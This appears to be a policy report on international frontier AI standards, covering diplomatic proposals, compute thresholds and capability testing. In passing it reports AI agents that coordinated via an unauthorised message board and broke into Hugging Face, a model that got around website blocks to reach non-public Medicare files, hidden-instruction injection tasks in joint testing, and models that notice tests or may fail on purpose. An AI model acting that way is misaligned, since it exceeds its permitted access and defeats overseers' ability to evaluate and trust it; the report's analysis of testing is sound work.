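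Setting a threshold requires a political decision, and a reliable method of measurement has to come first. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. They disagreed for years about how to estimate yields from a distance, and Washington accused Moscow of probable violations. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. No outside body set the limit, so two governments can agree on a threshold without a common standard-setter. But this one took 16 years to come into force, and a model's capabilities are harder to measure than an explosion.

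The hotline, the most urgent step, therefore does not depend on Beijing accepting anyone's leadership. Who leads becomes a serious question when the two governments try to agree on a shared method, and an even harder one when they try to agree on a threshold, particularly if other countries are to join.

### Could Beijing accept American leadership?

China has worked under an American chair in SC 42 for eight years, which is the best evidence that it could accept standards led by Washington. It can do this because the chair cannot impose a text and each national body has one vote. If Americans led the drafting of a frontier standard under similar rules, Beijing could take part without appearing to submit to Washington. OpenAI's proposal would help in one respect, since it leaves each government free to decide whether to adopt the standard.

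China also has its own reasons to want better tests. According to Brown, Bessent said in the Axios interview that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their open models were. He said that Kimi, Moonshot's model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent has an interest in portraying Beijing as worried, but the concern is plausible, because the Chinese government fears losing control of information at least as much as any other government. American developers know a great deal about how advanced models fail, and China could learn from a standard that drew on this knowledge.

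The case against China accepting standards led by Washington is about who would be in charge. Chinese officials would find it hard to defend giving CAISI, which has a mandate to ensure American dominance, a say over Alibaba or DeepSeek. A process that began with ten of America's partners and invited China after they had written the text would also resemble the kind of exclusive group that the 2023 initiative opposes.

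Chip controls strengthen this objection. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial from the week before Shenzhen, accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It also warns against turning technical questions into a contest between blocs. Washington can answer that rivals often cooperate on safety while denying each other weapons technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. That is a fair defense of a hotline but a less persuasive one of a capability threshold, because a limit that both sides respected would also preserve the American lead, and Beijing would have to trust that this was not the purpose.

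A threshold for open-weight releases would be especially contentious. Chinese companies win users abroad with open models despite having fewer advanced chips, whereas the leading American developers mostly sell access to closed ones. A rule against releasing weights above a certain capability could be justified on safety grounds, but it would hurt China more. Beijing would probably demand something in return, such as access to chips or outside testing of the closed American models.

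Beijing also has to consider what standards Washington would pursue. Trump has at various times opposed guardrails, rejected joint work on governing AI, agreed to a dialogue, and endorsed minimum guardrails without defining them. China could reasonably wait for a more settled American position before committing to anything demanding. American negotiators have similar doubts about China, because its public commitments to human control are general and its domestic tests focus on political content.

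Beijing seems likely to accept a hotline. It could also accept a method with American authors if Chinese experts helped write it and a body such as ISO or a joint technical group published it. It is unlikely to accept a threshold set through a CAISI-run process. If Washington cares more about the content of standards than about getting credit for them, it could offer to share the chair with Beijing.

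Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They could agree there on who will answer the incident channel and which events each side will report, without first deciding who leads on anything else.

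## What do other governments and the United Nations want?

The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced would leave out nearly every country that a dangerous model could harm. Several of those countries want more than warnings between the United States and China. On 21 September 2026, the day OpenAI asked the United States to lead on standards, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of frontier AI. France, Britain and Australia have since proposed their own plans.

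### The September call

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of 22 leaders and ministers. Two are Finnish, one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and the rest come from 19 other countries, making 20 countries in total. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries in the version the Dutch government published on 22 September, so either another country had joined or the count includes Finland twice.

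The signatories include Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which also helped found China's WAICO. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. None of the leading frontier developers is headquartered in a signatory country, so these governments are mostly asking foreign companies to change what they do.

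They make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

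Companies are an odd target for this request, because they can promise to test their models but only governments can make testing mandatory. The governments with the most power over the leading developers did not join. The signatories could still require tests of any company that sells to their citizens, and Australia now plans to do something similar.

The request to UN members is more ambitious. An institution that set standards and verified compliance would be the kind of central authority that Washington rejects. But the leaders only want to explore the idea, and the power to convene states is modest. Governments would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the text doesn't commit them to doing anything afterwards.

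### France's Paris Call

France launched its own text on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which had all signed the September call, joined it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies that also joined, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into. Cohere, whose chief executive has accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel, signed alongside two of them. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list.

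The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. The framework would cover loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and benchmarks. The published results and the repository would be useful even if the signatories did nothing else, because governments without a testing institute could reuse the methods and compare results.

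The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. The promise therefore depends on each country's rules, and a developer whose government has set no standard has little to comply with. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks effective enforcement, although the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms.

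The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the areas that urgently need results. The official Canadian version omits verification. This may be just an editing slip, but it is relevant because verification would let one government check the promises of another's companies.

### Could Europe's code become the template?

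The European Union already has much of what the September call asks for. The AI Act's duties and the code of practice cover frontier models, though the EU's delayed harmonised standards do not. The drafters of the code took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the code in July 2025.

In outline, under the chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a safety framework and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. It then assesses each of its most capable models for four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In most cases it must bring in independent evaluators. It sends the results to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, ranging from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days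 for serious harm to someone's health.

There are good practical reasons to use this chapter as an international template. Most of the leading Western developers have already signed it, so another government that adopted the same requirements would add little to their costs. The chapter already exists, whereas an ISO standard would take years. It also covers risks that ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention.

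But the code would serve better as a first draft for an international committee than as a finished standard. Like 42001, it lets each developer set its own level of acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge the choice. Developers also send their evidence to Brussels, so if a country such as Kenya or Australia copied the text, it would need its own office to read the reports and staff who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. Countries outside the EU had no vote on the code, so they would have reason to want changes before adopting it. The Trump administration would probably regard it as the kind of burdensome foreign rule that CAISI has orders to resist.

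The EU has pursued a broader agenda at the United Nations. According to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), senior Commission official Roberto Viola told the UN's new AI forum in July that it was a "unique moment" because all UN members were meeting to discuss AI governance. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that the EU wanted to discuss who controls the data and computing power behind AI, and why systems cost more and work less well in languages with little training data. The EU also treated training and skills for developing countries as a core condition of good governance. These subjects matter a great deal to countries that buy AI rather than build it, and the EU would need their support to turn its code into a wider standard.

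### Britain offers to be the broker

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain wanted to lead international work on AI standards. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he offered Britain as an honest broker for global principles and standards, and planned to use its coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to reach agreement. He pointed out that Britain is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, and works with China, India and Brazil. He also argued that elected governments should make the basic decisions about AI.

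Britain may have been missing from the September call because a broker has some reason not to sign one side's text before the talks begin. The G20 is a sensible place for the talks because it includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the African Union. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff to draft a technical text, so Britain would have to find drafters elsewhere. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is an obvious candidate.

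In October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its plan to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It says it is acting now because capabilities have outpaced several of the practices used to manage them and risks are emerging earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It plans to draw on three years of testing and its partnership with the American centre, CAISI. It adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

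This order of work has clear advantages. Developers are more likely to show an institute what goes wrong if it is writing advice than if it is gathering evidence for a penalty, and practices that have already worked at several companies make a better standard than untested ones devised by a committee. The risk is that the work never goes beyond voluntary advice, which the company that most needs to change its practices can ignore.

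AISI also has little choice. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that its access to models before release has been under threat. Because it depends on developers' goodwill, it can hardly begin by demanding powers over them, which only Parliament can grant.

Some members of Parliament want it to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party House of Commons committee, identifies ten gaps in British rules. Among them are:

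- statutory access to models;
- mandatory incident reporting;
- controls on training and on a company's internal use of its models;
- a power to stop a dangerous model;
- stronger safeguards before a release that nobody can reverse, such as open weights.

The committee also sees "a window of opportunity" for British leadership abroad, but the gaps at home make that harder. Britain is one of the few countries that could bind a leading developer directly, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other governments may ask why Britain wants global standards before it has used that power.

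On 30 November Burnham again called for global action. He warned that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could endanger data security and escape human control, LaCasse reports. A few days later, developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles had brought the parties together at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that works on relations with the United States, drafted the text.

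The ten principles commit developers to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", stays under human control, and respects human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether they bind anyone. They are also far from being a standard, because no evaluator could test a model against "honest by design" without much more work on what honesty means and how to measure it. Nvidia's signature has some significance because its chief executive had opposed the American plan for a standards body, but agreeing that people should stay in control is much easier than accepting a test that one's own product might fail.

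### Australia's six duties

Australia has gone further than Britain in proposing binding rules. On 10 November the government announced six duties for frontier developers that want to operate there, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A developer would have to:

- keep security controls in place during development and deployment;
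- take responsibility for managing serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish its safety and security frameworks;
- comply with standards as they are updated.

A new regulator could impose significant penalties and would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government has not said how large the penalties would be or given a date for the legislation.

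An incident in June helps explain the plan. An OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model obtained no personal details, and the data has since become public. The model was doing an ordinary research task, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, so a standard limited to dangerous experiments would not have covered the Australian case.

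The duty to follow updated standards could be the most important of the six. It would give legal force to standards that have not been written yet, and Australia would have to decide whose to accept. If it accepted whatever CAISI or an industry body published, American drafters could change Australian obligations without a vote in Australia's parliament. If it wrote its own, developers might find it simpler to delay releases in a market of about 28 million people. Australia therefore has a strong interest in an international standard that it helps write. Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026) reports that Albanese urged the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks three days before the Security Council met.

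### Positions in Asia and Africa

OpenAI's ten partner countries have taken quite different approaches. Canada is the only one that belongs to the institutes' network and signed both autumn declarations. South Africa is not on OpenAI's list but is included here as a second African signatory.

| Country | September call, at launch | Paris Call, 9 November | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
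| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | Only through the EU |
| India | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |

Japan prefers disclosure to compulsion. It started the Hiroshima process when it chaired the G7 in 2023, and the AI law it passed in May 2025 has no penalties for developers. South Korea's law, in force since 22 January 2026, is stricter. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

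India wants wide access to AI and few binding rules. In its November 2025 guidelines, it found no need for a separate AI law at that stage. The summit it hosted in New Delhi three months later ended with a statement that contains no binding commitments. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that 86 countries signed it.

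Singapore has concentrated on making other people's standards compatible. It published a testing toolkit, AI Verify, in 2022, and a year later worked with NIST to map the toolkit onto the American risk framework, so that a company could use much of the same evidence for both. This is a sensible strategy for a small trading country, which would suffer if American, Chinese and European standards diverged.

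Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the September call. Kenya's national strategy for 2025 to 2030 puts digital infrastructure, data and local research first, and the call's promise of access to expertise in every region fits those priorities. Kenya is also trying to influence standards as a member of the institutes' network, which finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, around the time of its meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Last summer, France also included Kenya, India, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the G7's discussions on AI.

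### What the United Nations can do

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military uses. One is a scientific panel. Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* describes a design with 40 members and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a co-chair.

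The panel published a brief on misbehaving AI agents as the General Assembly opened in September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes the brief's finding that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they attacked Hugging Face. Such a brief can help a government with no AI institute avoid relying on the developer's account alone, although the panel cannot make a company hand over its records.

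The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies, academics and civil society, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed in January that the Dialogue produce a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and basic transparency requirements. The scientific panel and national regulators would help develop it. A forum of 193 countries that meets for two days could not write such a text itself, but it could ask the institutes' network for a draft, comment on it and give it wider support. Even this would be slow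 with only one session a year.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every country. France held its presidency in September and on the 23rd convened the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Council.

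Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman told the meeting companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. He repeated the requests OpenAI had made two days earlier for common standards and incident reporting. He also asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities.

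Amodei began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities. Countries outside his coalition of democracies could support the ban and might benefit from the verification. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

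ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the companies' heads as pleading with the UN to set controls. Most of the requests in Xinhua's account are more modest, because standards, reporting and verification would still leave governments to decide what to do with the results.

Member states were divided. France argued that AI is a matter of international security, and therefore one for the Council, because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. Michael Kratsios replied for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position to the United States, consistent with Beijing's usual support for the UN.

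The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council is unlikely to create a body with power over their developers. Something like Amodei's narrow ban is more plausible. In 2004 the Council required every country to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could also require governments to make developers test whether their models help with such weapons. The United States already wants the ban on biological weapons enforced, and neither country benefits if terrorists can make a virus. Such a resolution would still need an agreed test.

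### Should countries without frontier developers have a vote?

Interest in AI at the UN has grown quickly. In September, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. Influence over AI governance has not spread as widely. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report that found 118 countries were outside every major AI governance initiative, while only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. The New Delhi statement and the Global Dialogue have since reduced the number of countries left out, but attending a summit does not by itself give a country a say in setting standards.

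The main argument for giving these countries a vote is that they bear risks they cannot control. Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that entered its Medicare website. A pandemic or a botnet that began with an American model could do most of its damage elsewhere. Countries with leading developers also receive the tax revenue, jobs and military advantages, so if they decide alone, they are likely to accept more risk than countries that share the danger but not most of the gains would. Albanese made this point more generally when he told the General Assembly that the UN's mission "cannot be entrusted solely to the great powers" (quoted in Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law*, 2026).

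There is also a practical argument for involving more governments. Incident reporting works only if the countries where incidents happen take part, and a government is more likely to report incidents to a system it helped design.

However, voting rights would not necessarily make standards stricter. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* summarises a joint statement by two groups, which complain that a handful of American and Chinese companies dominate AI and control more than 90% of its data centre capacity. Their first concern is who owns and benefits from AI. A government might well vote against a limit on releasing open weights if it shares that concern and its universities and businesses depend on free Chinese models. That would be a legitimate choice, but it could disappoint people who favour wide voting because they expect it to produce caution.

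American reluctance seems to explain weak texts better than the number of signatures does, though the pattern is uncertain with so few cases. The usual objection to wide membership is that it slows and weakens standards, and New Delhi seems to support this, since 86 countries agreed on nothing binding. But the smaller agreements of 2026 were not much stronger. The White House accord, between one government and six companies, is also voluntary, and CeSIA found the Paris Call toothless with six governments. The September call asked for mandatory testing with 20 or 21 countries behind it, though it is easy to ask for rules that fall mainly on other countries' companies.

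Arms control supports the complaint about speed more than the one about dilution. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, bans an entire class of weapons and lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, so a nearly universal agreement can be demanding. But negotiators worked on it from 1980 to 1992, and it took effect in 1997. Frontier AI may change radically in far less time.

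The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a possible model for a compromise. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987, it took effect in January 1989, and every UN member later joined. If consensus fails, members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits then bind all members, including those that voted against them.

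A frontier AI standard could start with a small group in the same way and then require separate majorities from countries with frontier developers and countries without them. So few countries have frontier developers that the United States and China together might be able to block any standard. They can already do that today, but under this rule they could no longer adopt a standard for everyone else without majority support from the countries that have no frontier developers.

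Such a rule would suit decisions about how much risk is acceptable, but it would work much less well for designing tests, because a majority of governments can be wrong about whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. A country's influence on test design will depend on having people who can run the tests and argue about the results, so the September call's request for scientific capacity in every region may matter to Kenya as much as a vote.

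## What would a frontier AI standard have to measure, and can it be measured?

The 2026 proposals call for common standards on which models the rules cover, what dangerous things those models can do, how far AI has taken over AI research, and how serious an incident is. Each standard needs a quantity that two laboratories would measure in the same way. The number of operations used to train a model comes fairly close to meeting this requirement, but measures of the danger it poses are much further from it.

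### Which models the rules cover

Lawmakers have mostly identified frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common estimate for the main training run is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion). A developer can calculate this before training starts, when there is no model to test.

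The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later training, according to a forum post that cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

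| Total training compute | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁵ | Systemic risk only if the Commission designates the model | Not a frontier model |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| Above 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are therefore not frontier models under California law. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same forum thread, points out. But California requires a transparency report only for new frontier models, and its definition of a critical incident also refers to frontier models, so neither the transparency duty nor the incident-reporting duty would apply to a Claude model below the threshold. South Korea's law has the same gap. California's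 technology department must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and now has a good reason to recommend a change.

The European threshold probably covers nearly all of these models, although Kaplan gave only an upper limit and many used "considerably less". A model below 10²⁵ would have used less than half the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

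EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the threshold is too low because it is about 100 times below the level of leading models and could burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first claim by showing that some leading models are less than ten times above the threshold. The concern about costs is harder to dismiss, because more small developers will exceed a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper.

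Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Nesov guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If so, a developer could now use 10²⁶ operations to match a model that took 3 × 10²⁶, and one more improvement would put the same capability outside California's definition. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used to generate training data.

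A capability threshold avoids these problems because it depends on what the model can do, regardless of how the developer trained it. OpenAI has suggested measuring perplexity, which is another way to express a model's pretraining loss, or average prediction error. For example, a loss of three bits per token is a perplexity of 2³, or eight.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap that blocked models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The higher scores of o1 and o3 came from reinforcement learning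 after pretraining, which hardly changes the loss. Kaplan also warns that a cap on loss could push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

These examples nearly rule out a cap on loss alone. They are a weaker objection to what OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki actually proposed, which by Kaplan's own account was to set limits using loss and other measurements. Kaplan wants a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research.

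A standards body could also fix one weakness of loss as a measure. OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate it on their own text and in their own units, so their loss values can't be compared. A neutral laboratory could test every model on the same unpublished text and report loss per byte, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

A general capability score also has limits. A model with a middling average could be unusually good at breaking into computers, and a model can't be scored until it exists. It seems best to use compute to decide who must test, and the test results to decide who has further duties. The compute threshold can then stay low, provided the first test is light enough. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 when it was the AI Safety Institute, estimated one to two weeks for a light automated round, including checks and reporting,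 and several weeks for the most thorough testing. A small developer could manage the light round, particularly if a public institute ran it.

### What a model can do

A model has a dangerous capability if it can help someone do serious harm that they could not easily have done without it. The most direct test is a trial in which people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Such trials are slow, so testers rely more on question sets, tasks for AI agents such as finding a hidden file on a target computer, and experts who probe the model by hand.

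All of these methods can miss abilities that a better prompt, extra training or a new software tool could bring out, so a low score may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. In 2024 UK AISI thought it had "a long way to go" before its tests came near what a determined attacker could get from a model, and it considered the science too young to certify any system as safe.

Many of the tests have since become too easy for models. METR measures general ability at software work with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days, and METR ideally needs several people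 to try each one. Finding out how hard such tasks are is expensive, and testers will need even longer tasks for the next models.

The uncertainty is already large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the benchmark, and METR had guessed how long humans would take on many of the longest tasks. If a law had imposed extra duties at 24 hours, nobody could have determined whether the model was over the limit.

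Different analyses of the same data can also produce different results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Yet the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable any one model is, and a legal threshold depends on the latter.

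Equal multiples of time also do not represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

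Tasks that a computer can score may also overstate models' abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgement matters a good deal in research, and a standard built only on automatically scored tasks would not measure it.

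### What the institutes learned by testing together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises to find out how testing should work across countries. Its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led in November 2024 as a proof of concept on a single model. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers the second, which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led to examine whether results change with the language of the test.

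The third exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

For the Singaporean strand, the institutes assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public benchmarks, while Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud such as phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They then tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file with hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group was vague enough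 that the agent could cause a leak by accident, such as a request to email someone who shared a name with another contact. Two other models judged the results, and people checked them.

The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, according to a summary from UK AISI. Overall, they did marginally better in English than in the other languages, though in some cases they did worse. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for the closed model and 35% for the open one. In an earlier exercise with conversational tasks, the best rates had reached about 99%.

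The exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the fall from 99% does not mean that models had become less safe. But it should seriously concern anyone setting a pass mark, because a model that almost always refuses a harmful question in a chat may still carry out a harmful task when it has tools. A certificate based on chat tests could therefore be badly misleading about an agent.

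The pass rate also depends on what counts as a pass. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task or, in the group of vague tasks, if it could not operate its tools. The pass rate therefore combines safety with usefulness and technical skill. That is defensible, since an assistant that refuses everything is useless, but a regulator worried about fraud would want the harmful failures counted separately.

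The cybersecurity strand examined whether different testers get the same answer. Three members of the network, including the EU's AI Office, ran the same evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah and colleagues devote separate appendices to variations in the prompt and to bugs in the agents' virtual machines, both of which can change a score even when the model stays the same. A test standard would have to specify the prompt and the test environment, much as a standard for measuring length specifies the temperature.

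### Models that notice the test

AI testers, unlike engineers who test brakes, have to worry that what they are testing will behave better during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent at work.

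There is some evidence that a model can act differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. After researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A good score might therefore partly depend on the model suspecting that it is being tested.

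This affects tests of behaviour most. A high capability score is fairly safe evidence, because a model gains nothing by pretending to solve a hard problem that it cannot solve. A low score is less reliable because a model could fail on purpose, which UK AISI was already concerned about in 2024. Realistic tests help, but they could let an agent do real damage. The institutes used simulated tools in their joint exercise to prevent this, but a capable model may notice that a simulated bank is fake.

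A standard could at least require testers to report how often a model mentioned being tested, and to compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. Inspecting the model's internal activity would be better, but outsiders need deep access from the developer to do so. No one yet has a reliable way to prove that a model did not notice it was being tested.

### How much of the research AI does

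OpenAI and Anthropic both want to track recursive self-improvement (RSI), but the term covers several quantities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The share of work that AI performs is a simple measure, but it is easy to misread. Suppose AI does half of a project ten times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. If AI's share rises to 90%, the project runs about 5.3 times as fast. A modest increase in the share can bring a large increase in speed, but the remaining human work limits the project's speed however fast the AI becomes.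 Companies also have to decide what to count. Lines of code are easy to count, but AI may write most of them while people still make the important decisions.

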